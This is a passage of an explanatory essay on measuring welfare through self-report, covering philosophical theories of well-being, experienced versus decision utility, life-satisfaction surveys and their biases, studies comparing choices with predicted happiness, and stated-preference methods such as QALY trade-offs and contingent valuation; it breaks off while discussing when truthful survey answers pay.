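# Asking people to report their own utility: self-report as a measure of welfare, and the problem of self-deception

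## What does it mean to report your own utility?

Self-report measures welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it, by asking that person. Psychologists, economists and national statistics offices all use it. Their most common tool is a single question answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The standard wording, from the OECD's survey guidelines, *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?"

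Suppose an interviewer asks a nurse this question and she answers 7. Her answer could reflect how pleasant her days are, or how much of what she wanted from life she has got. It could also reflect her mood that afternoon, or the impression she wants to make on the interviewer. Economists use the word utility for several of these things. What her answer measures therefore depends on what welfare is and on how she arrived at the number.

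### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Roger Crisp explains all three and the standard objections to them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest form in 1789, measured an experience by its intensity and duration. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing you were on it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from friendship or work when they value it for its own sake, so hedonism can explain why the machine repels us. If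 hedonism is right, the nurse's 7 is good evidence of her welfare to the extent that she can recall her pleasant and unpleasant hours and add them up.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Someone on Nozick's experience machine who wants to write a great novel has not written one, so the theory avoids his objection, but it has trouble with foolish desires. If only present desires count, an angry boy who holds a gun to his head to spite his mother does best by pulling the trigger. If all the desires of a lifetime count equally, Derek Parfit's addict does well, because every morning he badly wants, and gets, a free drug that gives him no pleasure. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves the problem of the addict, but not that of a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and prefers to stay because he has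 no idea what life outside is like. Some theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts. Crisp, following Aristotle, objects more generally that we want things because we think them good, so wanting them cannot be what makes them good.

On a desire theory, the nurse is a good judge of what she wants but a less reliable judge of whether she has it. If she wants a faithful husband and wrongly believes she has one, she can sincerely answer 7 and be mistaken about her own welfare.

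Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Critics call this elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the items benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Self-report has the least authority on objective list theories, since a doctor or a friend may be better placed than the nurse to judge whether she has some of the items. It has the most authority on a view that L. W. Sumner defended in the 1990s, which bases welfare on the person's own satisfaction with her life.

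The choice of welfare theory also determines what counts as an error. If a man on the experience machine sincerely answers 9 and reports his feelings accurately, his answer is correct under hedonism but much too high under a desire theory.

### Senses of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) draws a similar distinction in economics between experienced utility, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, and decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Bentham used "utility" to mean experienced utility, while modern economists nearly always mean decision utility. In the paper's example, a man with profound amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

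Kahneman and colleagues divided experienced utility further. Instant utility is the pleasure or distress of a single moment, as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is her later verdict on a whole episode, and predicted utility is her belief about an episode still to come. Total utility is what an ideal bookkeeper would compute from the moments. They derived it from three rules: adding a neutral stretch of time changes nothing, improving a moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one makes the whole better. Anyone who accepts these rules must rank episodes by an integral over time,

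U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. Duration therefore matters: twenty minutes at a given level of pain are twice as bad as ten.

People's memory of an experience can largely ignore how long it lasted. In one study, patients undergoing a colonoscopy rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the final moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which averaged 23 minutes and varied a great deal. In another study, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On a separate trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one, although it contained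 all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Their choices followed remembered utility and failed to maximise total utility. These were brief episodes in which people sat passively, a limitation noted in the paper, and people may judge a whole life differently. The studies do establish that "her utility" can refer to several quantities that diverge in ordinary people.

### The instruments

Survey designers have written a question for most of these quantities. The OECD tells interviewers that the life-satisfaction question is meant to capture a considered evaluation of life rather than the respondent's current emotional state. It also tells survey designers to put the question early and to keep it away from questions about health or household finances, which could influence the answer.

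In the Cantril ladder question, people imagine a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, and say which step they are on. The Gallup World Poll puts this question to more than 100,000 people in about 130 countries in a typical year, and the World Happiness Report ranks countries by the average answer, as Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* explains. The image of a ladder may affect how people interpret the question. Lund University describes an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in which the question often made people think of wealth and power. Someone thinking about these could give a different number from someone thinking about contentment.

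Happiness questions are about feelings. In the OECD version, people report how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from "not at all" to "all of the time". Because a person's yesterday may be unusual, the OECD advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. A separate question covers how worthwhile people find the things they do, which is closer to a sense of meaning than to pleasure.

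Momentary sampling comes closest to measuring instant utility. A device beeps during the day, and the person records what she is doing and how she feels. This removes most of the need to remember, but it demands far more of people than a single survey question does. The day reconstruction method is a less demanding substitute in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one.

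In the other branch, stated preferences, researchers ask what a person would choose or how much she would pay, for instance for a quieter street or a lower risk of illness. They use the answers to estimate decision utility. The answers are often in units of money, which makes them convenient for comparing costs with benefits.

### From Bentham to revealed preference and back

Nineteenth-century economists mostly used utility in Bentham's sense. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine" that would continuously plot a person's pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve between two dates would give the quantity of happiness in that period. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could test whether one person gets more satisfaction than another from the same income, and that economists who made such comparisons were introducing a value judgement. Starting in 1938,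 Paul Samuelson showed how to build a theory of consumer demand on choices alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers it. Revealed preference gave economists something they could observe, rank and price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the present dominance of desire theories to this change.

Kahneman and colleagues attributed the neglect of experience to two arguments. The first is that nobody can observe it. The second is that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about their experience will choose whatever improves it. They answered the first by pointing out that psychologists measure loudness and warmth, which are just as private as pleasure. The reported strength of a sensation rises with the physical stimulus along similar curves for different people, and this holds for the pleasantness of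 sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. This is a good reply to the charge that such reports are meaningless, but a weaker reply to Robbins, since two people could produce the same curve while one of them felt everything more strongly. The toaster and cold-water examples answer the second argument.

Economists had meanwhile begun to use survey answers again. In the 1970s Bernard van Praag, at Leiden, asked large samples which incomes they would call good, sufficient or bad, and Richard Easterlin compared reported happiness with national income. The turning point for official statistics came in 2009, when a commission under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended that statistics offices collect such answers, as part of a case for looking beyond gross domestic product. Few OECD countries did so in 2013. By 2023, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective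 well-being* (2025), close to 90 per cent of them asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys, and some governments now use the results in budgeting. The OECD treats these answers as one component of welfare, alongside income, health, safety, social connections and others.

### A model of the answer

One equation serves for all these instruments:

report = f(welfare) + bias + noise

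The reporting function f is the rule a person uses to turn an inner state into a number on the scale. Bias is a systematic gap between the report and the state it is meant to describe. Noise is anything that randomly raises or lowers the answer, such as a misheard word or a bad night's sleep.

Noise is the least troublesome kind of error in self-reports, because averaging reduces it. When the same people answer a life-satisfaction question two weeks apart, their answers correlate at only about 0.6, so one person's score on one day is a rough guide. But if noise moves individual answers by about 2 points in either direction, it moves the average of 10,000 answers by only about 0.02. Averaging does not reduce bias in this way, because if everyone in the sample reports a point too high, the average is also a point too high.

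Whether bias matters depends on the comparison. We can compare two towns, assuming for now that people use the scale evenly, so that f leaves welfare unchanged.

| | True welfare | Report if both towns add 1 | Report if only Town A adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Town B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When both towns exaggerate by one point, the levels are wrong, but Town B still comes out ahead by half a point. Now suppose that only people in Town A think it bad manners to complain. A true 4 becomes a 5 while a true 4.5 stays at 4.5, and the worse-off town looks better off. A ministry that sent money to the town with the lower score would send it to the wrong place. In general,

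reported gap = true gap + difference between the biases,

and the ranking reverses whenever the biases differ by more than the true gap, in the opposite direction.

The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. If a woman always rates her life one point too high, the error cancels when we compare this year's answer with last year's. The comparison becomes biased when an event changes the size of the error. For example, if a training scheme leaves its members no better off but makes them grateful to the people running the survey, their scores rise. Self-deception, which means holding a false belief because one has a motive to hold it, would bias comparisons in a similar way if people deceive themselves more in some circumstances than in others.

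### The evidence for trusting reports

Defenders of self-report point out that people's answers correlate with many other things. Friends and relatives give ratings that broadly agree with a person's own. How strongly people smile correlates with their well-being scores about two years later, and satisfied people tend to have better health and longer lives. The best evidence is that satisfaction scores predict what people later do. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) followed about 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia. In all three countries, people who reported lower satisfaction one year were more likely to move house, leave a partner, change jobs or go into hospital the next, which the paper calls "get-me-out-of-here" actions. The relationship was close to linear in most cases. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction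 score predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social variables that included income, employment and marital status.

The score's advantage over the other variables was often small. In Germany, it accounted for 15.4 per cent of the variation in separations and the other variables for 15.1 per cent, in models that also took account of age and stable differences between people. The scores concerned a particular home, partner, job or state of health, so the result applies to life as a whole only by analogy. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the view that people pick their numbers arbitrarily. Because Kaiser and Oswald also compared the same people across years, a fixed habit of rounding up or down cannot explain the pattern either.

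Self-reports could still have a bias that changes with people's circumstances. A man who has half decided to leave his wife may underrate the marriage to justify leaving, and his low score will then predict his departure very well. Brain scans and blood tests don't solve this problem. As Kaiser and Oswald point out, researchers can locate happiness in the brain only by matching brain activity to happiness reports that they assume are meaningful.

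A correlation also has nothing to do with levels. If everyone reported 5 plus half of their true welfare, reports and welfare would correlate perfectly, and a person whose life stood at 0 would answer 5. And two measures can agree because they share an error. When Ed Diener and colleagues tested their Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire, on 53 elderly people in Illinois, the ratings of trained interviewers correlated at 0.43 with the people's own. A critic writing on the blog Replication Index objects that someone keen to look content on paper will also try to look content in an interview. In symbols, let W be welfare and b the bias in a person's own report, and suppose that a fraction c of that bias also reaches the observer. Leaving noise aside, the covariance of the two ratings is

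Var(W) + c·Var(b) + (1 + c)·Cov(W, b).

Even if everyone had the same welfare, so that the first and last terms were zero, the ratings would still agree as long as c was above zero.

In the colonoscopy study, doctors and patients made the same error of neglecting how long the procedure lasted. The doctors' views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic correlated at only 0.05 with the procedure's duration. Their ratings of patients' discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own ratings, but the shared error makes this agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

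## Do people choose what they say would make them happiest?

If satisfaction answers measured utility as modern economists understand it, a person choosing between two jobs would take the one she expected to be more satisfied with. Economists have tested this by asking people which option they would choose and which would make them happier, and by comparing satisfaction scores with the hours people actually work. People's choices usually match their expected or reported satisfaction. When they don't, people often choose more money even though they expect another option to make them happier.

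### Sleep or income

In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave hypothetical choices to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University, 2,699 people in total. All three groups considered a choice between two jobs. One pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves time for only about 6 hours of sleep. People said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life or, in some versions, make them more satisfied with life.

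The study compares choices with predicted rather than actual happiness because people often misjudge how they will feel. If someone takes the better-paid job and ends up miserable, she may have forecast badly, or she may have known she would be miserable and wanted the money anyway. We can distinguish the two by asking her, when she chooses, how happy she expects each job to make her.

On average, choice and predicted well-being agreed 83 per cent of the time. The disagreements ran mostly in one direction, whereas careless answers would produce them in both. Among Denver patients who answered both questions about the two jobs, 12 per cent expected to be happier in the job that allowed more sleep but would take the one that paid more, while 1 per cent did the opposite. In the telephone survey, the figures were 7 and 1 per cent. The students, who answered a longer list of scenarios, chose against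 their own forecasts more often. The table leaves out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option / second option | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep / higher income | 23% | 1% |
| Artistic legacy / higher income | 17% | 8% |
| Visiting family / saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| Sociable college / selective college | 22% | 3% |
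| Following an interest / practical career | 35% | 3% |
| Apple / orange | 3% | 2% |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method. Little besides enjoyment matters when choosing a piece of fruit, so choice and predicted happiness should match, and they nearly did.

The two largest gaps in the table should be read with more caution. Answering both questions may make people exaggerate the contrast between them or try to be consistent, so Benjamin and colleagues also asked separate groups one question each. Among students, the gap for sleep and income remained: 46 per cent expected to be happier with the higher income and 66 per cent chose it. For the college and career scenarios, the gap reversed. In one group, 61 per cent expected to be happier in the practical career, while in the other only 50 per cent chose it. These groups had only about 100 students each, but the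 reversal makes it hard to say how people trade happiness against a career. In Denver, where separate groups answered each question for five scenarios, only sleep and income showed a clear gap.

The students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, the eleven other aspects together explained 21 per cent, and all twelve explained 41 per cent. With the other ratings held fixed, a one-point rise in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.46-point rise on a six-point scale of choice. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. Predicted happiness was by far the most important single consideration, but the students also gave weight to other aspects of life beyond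 their predicted happiness.

How many people will give up happiness also depends on what they get in return. In one scenario, Denver patients chose between earning $40,000 as an artist with a lasting legacy and earning more as a commercial artist with none. When the commercial job paid $42,000, 3 per cent chose the job they predicted would make them less happy. At $80,000, 17 per cent did. Across four salary levels, 24 per cent did so at least once, so any single version of the scenario understates how many people would give up some happiness at some salary.

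### What this does to prices

In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. This is a problem for a common use of satisfaction data. To put a price on something that nobody sells, such as a quiet street, economists estimate how much satisfaction rises with quiet and how much it rises with income, and divide one by the other:

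price of quiet = effect of quiet on satisfaction ÷ effect of income on satisfaction

Suppose a quiet street and an extra $1,000 a year would each add 0.1 points to someone's utility. She would give up $1,000 a year for the quiet. If her answer to a satisfaction question reflects the full benefit of the quiet but only half the benefit of the money, the formula values the quiet at $2,000 a year. A government that relied on the formula would spend more on noise barriers than residents themselves would choose.

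The bias is smaller for some questions than others. In the Denver survey, predicted life satisfaction conflicted with choice in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for each of two questions about happiness. People judging their life satisfaction may already be counting things such as achievement that a question about feelings leaves out.

### Medical residencies

People may answer a question about an imaginary job without much thought, so *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin et al., 2014) studies a real decision. American medical students finish their training in a residency, a hospital post lasting three to seven years. They rank the programmes where they have had interviews, the programmes rank them, and a central algorithm makes the matches. The algorithm is designed so that students have almost nothing to gain by misreporting their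 preferences. Students also deliberate for months and have plenty of advice, so haste or ignorance is a less plausible explanation of their choices.

Benjamin and his co-authors surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools shortly after they had submitted their rankings. The students reported how they had ranked their four favourite programmes, how happy and satisfied they expected to be at each, and how they rated each on nine features, such as prestige, stress and social life. Their answers gave two sets of weights for the features, one implied by their choices and one by their predicted well-being.

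The two sets agreed in direction but differed in size. Compared with the student's choices, predicted well-being put less weight on a programme's prestige and on how well it suited her partner, and more on her social life. Life satisfaction and the Cantril ladder matched the choices more closely than happiness did. To test whether the discrepancy arose because students thought only of the residency when predicting happiness but of their whole careers when choosing, they were asked to predict their happiness in four periods that together covered the rest of their lives. Combining these predictions did not remove the discrepancy.

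Even so, when the researchers compared programmes two at a time, students often chose the one with the higher predicted well-being. Suppose a student's choices give prestige a weight of 2 and social life a weight of 1, while her predicted satisfaction gives them weights of 1 and 2. If one programme is better on both counts, her choice and her forecast will still agree. They can disagree only when one programme offers more prestige and the other a better social life. High agreement between choices and predicted satisfaction can therefore reflect easy comparisons. Such agreement makes predicted satisfaction useful for learning which of two options people prefer, but much less useful for learning how much of one thing they would give up for another.

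### Hours of work

The studies so far used people's forecasts of well-being. *Back to Bentham, Should We?* (Akay, Bargain and Jara, 2017) instead compares people's actual working hours with the satisfaction they reported in the British Household Panel Survey between 1996 and 2005. It covers only single people, because couples decide their hours together, and uses 5,501 yearly observations.

They estimated in two ways how much extra income would compensate people for losing an hour of leisure. The first method used people's choices, and assumed that each person picked her favourite from seven options between 0 and 60 hours of work a week, each with its own income after taxes and benefits. Changes in the tax and benefit rules altered what an extra hour paid, which helped to distinguish people who worked long hours because they liked work from those who did so because their wage was high. The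 second method used the part of overall life satisfaction that was associated with satisfaction with income and leisure, and estimated how that part rose with income and with leisure.

The two methods gave almost the same trade-off on average. Akay and colleagues also calculated how many weekly working hours would have maximised each person's satisfaction and compared this number with their actual hours. The average gap was about 4 hours, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and about 54 per cent of people worked within 10 hours of the number that would have satisfied them most.

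This match supports satisfaction data less strongly than it seems to. The gaps had a standard deviation of 21.4 hours, more than half a normal working week, so many people were far from their supposed best option and their deviations largely cancelled out. The match also depends partly on how the researchers prepared the satisfaction scores. When they used overall life satisfaction as people reported it, they could no longer detect a clear effect of leisure.

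The averages also hid differences between groups. Judged by their satisfaction, men, Londoners and highly educated people worked too much, while women, single parents and non-white people worked too little. People in poor health and people with long commutes also seemed to work too much. A nurse with a bad back may misjudge how tiring her shifts will be, or she may know but need the money for rent. If she misjudges, her satisfaction score is a better guide to what she wants than her behaviour is. If she needs the money, her behaviour shows what she prefers among the options open to her, not a mistake.

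Marc Fleurbaey and Hannes Schwandt took another approach and asked people directly whether they could be more satisfied. Akay and colleagues report that about 60 per cent could not think of an easy change that would raise their score. Many of those who could gave family obligations as a reason for not making it.

### What people have in mind when they answer

Part of the disagreement may arise because the two questions are about different things. Our nurse may consider the next twenty years and her children's future when she chooses a job, but may be thinking of how she has been doing lately when she rates her life.

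Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, turned this idea into a pair of equations. The utility that guides a well-informed, careful choice is

U = E[ Σ_τ δ_τ Σ_k λ_k u_k(c_τk) ].

Here c_τk stands for the circumstances of person k in period τ, such as her health, income and work, and u_k turns them into a single value for how well that period goes for her. The weight λ_k is how much the chooser cares about person k, with her own weight set at 1. The weight δ_τ is how much period τ matters to her, and E is an average over what she thinks might happen. A survey answer has the same form, but may use different weights and a different way of combining the circumstances:

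S = E[ Σ_τ d_τ Σ_k l_k s_k(c_τk) ].

For S to rank lives as U does, a person must in general weigh different times, people and parts of life when answering the survey much as she does when choosing. Researchers often make narrower assumptions about what an answer covers, usually without stating them. Some treat it as flow utility, meaning how life is going in the present period, while others take it to cover the future or the whole of life. They may also assume that it covers only the respondent, or that it includes her family.

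Suppose a better-paid job would make the nurse's own life worse by 2 points and her family's better by 3. If she gives her family the same weight as herself when choosing, the job is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and she takes it. If she gives her family a weight of only 0.3 when rating her life, her answer changes by −2 + 0.3 × 3 = −1.1, so it falls even though she made no error in choosing or in rating.

Benjamin and colleagues asked people which weights they use. In 2014 about 3,000 Americans answered one of eight well-being questions and then moved sliders to show what they had been thinking about. In 2022 another 1,497 people answered five questions and, after some training, divided 100 points among periods of time and 100 among groups of people. Of the 100 points for time, people answering the standard happiness and life-satisfaction questions gave roughly half to the past week, most of the rest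 to earlier periods, and only 11 to 14 to the future. Of the 100 points for people, they gave themselves 77 when answering about happiness and 72 when answering about life satisfaction. Their answers therefore reflect more than the present and more than their own lives, but include little about the future, when most effects of decisions occur.

Small changes in wording shifted the weights a great deal. When asked how happy they felt yesterday, people gave 88 points to the past week. When asked about "you and your family", they gave 54 points to family and 40 to themselves, but on a nearly identical question about personal well-being they gave 10 to family and 84 to themselves. A statistics office can therefore get much closer to what it wants to measure by choosing its words carefully.

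Interpretation also varied between groups. In the 2022 survey, adults under 36 gave the past week about 10 more points than those over 55 did, and people on low incomes gave it 6 more than people on high incomes did. Differences between the answers of younger and older adults may therefore partly reflect how they interpreted the question.

All of this relies on people knowing how they arrived at their answers, but they may have invented a plausible account afterwards. In defence of the method, Benjamin and colleagues point out that people's weights changed sensibly with the wording. The weights people gave to twelve parts of life, such as health and family, also correlated at 0.77 with weights from an earlier study of hypothetical choices. This is good evidence that the reports carry some information, but it does not rule out influences that people fail to notice, such as the weather or the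 previous question.

### Are the disagreements mistakes?

One explanation is that satisfaction is utility and people choose badly. This must sometimes be true, but it doesn't fit the main pattern well. Forecasting errors cannot explain why people go against their own forecasts, and only 7 per cent of the students called their disagreements a mistake, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Weak self-control is a better explanation, since someone may know that an early night would be better and still stay out. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked people what they would *want* themselves to choose. People's answers differed from what they expected to choose in 28 per cent of cases, but a sense of purpose still influenced choices after the researchers removed those cases.

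A second explanation is that people value other things besides satisfaction and will sometimes trade one for the other. Benjamin and colleagues write utility as U(H, X), where H is predicted happiness and X is everything else, including purpose and status. If only happiness mattered, changing X while holding H fixed would not affect choice. In their data, health affected choice only by making people expect to be happier, while status affected choice without changing how happy they expected to be. A possible objection is that if purpose makes people happy and they report happiness imprecisely, purpose will appear to matter in its own right. The researchers therefore had 230 students take the survey twice so that they could estimate the noise and correct for it. After the correction, the effect of happiness rose from 0.46 to 0.59, and that of purpose stayed at about 0.13.

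Evidence about where people live also suggests that they do not always choose what would satisfy them most. Benjamin and colleagues explain that if satisfaction were utility and people could move freely, average satisfaction should even out across American cities, because people would leave the less satisfying ones. Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv found that sizeable differences remain, and suggested that people accept less satisfaction in return for other things. This evidence is weaker than the residency rankings because moving is costly and jobs are hard to find.

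I find it hard to avoid the second explanation for at least some choices.

Satisfaction may still be a good measure of a person's own welfare, because people sometimes give it up to benefit others. If the nurse takes the job for her children's sake, her choice shows what she cares about, while her lower satisfaction may correctly show that she is worse off. The medical students who gave weight to their partners' wishes may be similar. A student who gives up happiness for a sense of purpose is different, because on a desire theory the purpose is part of her own welfare.

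The legal scholar Matthew Adler argued in 2013 that advocates of happiness surveys tend to blur the claim that the answers show how far people's preferences are satisfied with the claim that they show how good people's experiences are. The choice studies support his criticism, because one measure cannot track both when people knowingly prefer the option that would make them less happy. Adler also reviewed arguments for excluding some preferences about other people, such as racist ones, from any measure of welfare. If those arguments are right, even survey answers that perfectly matched people's choices would need correcting.

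A third view, held by Bentham and more recently by the economist Richard Layard, is that governments should promote happiness whatever people choose. No survey of choices can refute this, because it is a claim about what matters, not what people want. The usual argument against it is Nozick's experience machine. As in the job scenarios, one option would clearly make you happier, in this case the machine, so anyone who refuses it shows that she cares about more than happiness. People may refuse the machine because they distrust it or find it creepy, but the surveys strengthen the inference by showing that people make the same kind of choice between ordinary jobs.

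To draw a conclusion about welfare from this, Nozick's side must also assume that what a person wants for her own life, when she understands the options, is part of what is good for her. Hedonists reject that assumption, and would say that the student who takes the prestigious post over the happier one is worse off for it. For them, the question about yesterday's happiness is the better measure, and the choice studies are useful for showing where people left to themselves will not maximise their happiness. Someone who accepts the assumption can still use satisfaction scores to compare options that differ mainly in how enjoyable they are, but should be wary of the scores where money, status or a career is at stake.

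## Are stated preferences a better guide than satisfaction?

When the nurse takes a job for her children's sake, her satisfaction may fall even though she has made no mistake. Asking her what she would choose avoids this problem, because she can give her children and the future their full weight in her answer. Researchers can also ask about things nobody has experienced yet, which satisfaction reports can't cover. For example, they can ask a patient how much she would give up to have a drug that doesn't exist.

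Stated preferences concern imaginary choices, so people may not know what they would do, or may have no reason to think hard about it. They may also misjudge how an option would feel once they had it. Even an accurate answer gives only decision utility, which a hedonist will treat as indirect evidence of welfare.

### Giving up years or taking risks

Health economists use stated preferences to put different illnesses on one scale. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's state of health. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. Economists usually find the weights in between by asking people to make hypothetical trades.

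In the time trade-off, an interviewer asks the nurse to imagine living for 10 years with chronic back pain and then dying. He offers her a shorter life in full health instead. She accepts 9 healthy years and refuses 5, so he adjusts the offer until she finds the two lives equally good, which happens at 7 years. If u is the weight for a year with back pain, then

10 × u = 7 × 1, so u = 0.7.

A treatment that kept her free of pain for those 10 years would therefore be worth 3 QALYs.

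The standard gamble replaces the lost years with a risk of death. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement* describes the procedure. The nurse can keep her back pain for 10 years, or take a treatment that gives her 10 years in full health with probability p and kills her immediately with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference. Suppose this happens at 80 per cent. Then

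u = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The same back pain now has a weight of 0.8, and the treatment is worth only 2 QALYs. Differences in this direction are typical. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, traced them to the assumptions behind the two calculations. The time trade-off calculation assumes that people value every future year equally. If the nurse cares less about distant years, she will give up more of them to be rid of the pain, and her weight will come out too low. The standard gamble calculation assumes that people weigh probabilities accurately, but they tend to underweight large ones. An 80 per cent chance of a cure then seems smaller than it is, so she will require a higher chance before she accepts the gamble, and her weight will come out too high.

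Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, raises both values. Someone who thinks of the 10 years with back pain as already hers will be reluctant to give up any of them or to risk them all. In the simplest case of the model that Lipman and colleagues used, the corrected weight is

u = p ÷ (p + λ(1 − p)),

where λ is the number of times more heavily she counts a loss than a gain. If λ is 2, her answer of 0.8 falls to 0.67. The formula also works for the time trade-off if p is the share of years she keeps, so her 0.7 falls to 0.54. Since the correction is the same for both methods, loss aversion alone cannot explain why they disagree.

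Lipman and colleagues tested the full correction on 99 students in Rotterdam. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three fairly mild health states by both methods. They also answered questions that revealed how each of them treated losses, probabilities and distant years. The two methods gave significantly different weights before the correction, but the difference disappeared for all three states afterwards. This is good evidence about the source of the disagreement, though both methods could still share an error. The formulas also apply only if people treat life with the illness as their starting point.

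The correction also assumes that loss aversion distorts what the students really want. Lipman and colleagues took no position on whether loss aversion is irrational. On a desire theory, someone who still hates the idea of losing years after careful thought may be reporting her preference, in which case the uncorrected answer is better.

Some problems would remain even if the two methods always agreed. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* explains that the time trade-off works only if the value of a health state doesn't depend on how long it lasts. A man who could put up with severe pain for a month might find ten years of it unbearable, so a weight from one duration may be wrong for the other. People also have reasons to stay alive that have little to do with their health. If the nurse refuses to give up even one year because her children need her, her back pain gets a weight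 of 1, as if it did her no harm.

### Asking for a price

In contingent valuation, researchers ask what people would pay for something that has no market price. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, counts thousands of such studies in more than 130 countries, on subjects from vaccines to sports stadiums. They are particularly useful for measuring what economists call passive use, which means caring about a place or a species without visiting or seeing it. Market behaviour reveals almost nothing about this kind of value.

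The method became controversial after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. In a survey for the state of Alaska, Carson and his colleagues estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. A separate estimate of the recreation lost in Prince William Sound came to only $4 million. Almost all of the $3 billion therefore depended on what people said they would pay to protect a coast that most of them would never see.

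A serious survey of this kind takes much longer than a satisfaction question. The *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire had 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards. Interviewers describe the damage, a government plan to prevent it and a tax to pay for the plan. They then ask whether the person would vote for the plan at a particular cost. Researchers vary the cost from person to person so they can estimate how support falls as the cost rises.

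Even honest answers to such questions are a poor way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Roughly,

willingness to pay = gain in utility ÷ utility of an extra dollar.

A rich man may offer $500 for a quieter street while a nurse offers $100. If $100 matters more to her than $500 does to him, she would benefit more despite offering less. Satisfaction scores at least avoid this problem.

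### Do people pay what they say?

Many economists expect people to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands, an error known as hypothetical bias. Paul Samuelson, by contrast, argued in 1954 that people would pretend to care less about a public good, such as clean air, than they do, in the hope that others would pay for it.

Both errors occur. Carson reports a 2005 meta-analysis in which Murphy and three co-authors compared experiments that required real payment with experiments that did not. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so a typical group that would really pay $100 would say it would pay $135. The mean was higher because of a few very large overstatements.

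Carson and his colleagues compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a fishing lake or how much more they pay for a house in a cleaner area. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.96. The correlation between the two was 0.78.

The two results are compatible, because the laboratory subjects were told repeatedly that their answers would have no effect. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, likewise found overstatement in some settings but not all. The ratio of 0.89 still calls for caution, because Carson notes that published studies cluster around ratios either close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers' expectations affect what they publish. The comparisons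 also come from goods that leave some trace in behaviour, so they cannot confirm the $3 billion figure. People who care about a coast only from a distance don't travel to it or buy a house near it. The best check for goods of that sort is a referendum. Carson reports that surveys predicted the vote well in the few American cases where they closely matched a real ballot question.

### When does it pay to tell the truth?

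In 2007, Carson and Theodore Groves offered an explanation, summarised in Carson's 2012 paper, of why some surveys produce overstatement and others don't. They treated answering a survey as an economic decision and asked what a self-interested person would gain from each reply.

Suppose cleaning a river is worth v dollars to the nurse, and the survey asks whether she would support doing so at a tax of c dollars. If her yes raises the probability of the project by Δ, her expected gain from saying yes is

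Δ × (v − c).

If the river is worth $60 to her and the tax is $40, a yes gives her a chance of gaining $20. If the tax is $80, a yes gives her a chance of losing $20, so she should say no. Her best answer is the true one in both cases, however small Δ is. But if she is sure that nobody will act on the survey, Δ is zero and a false answer does her no harm.

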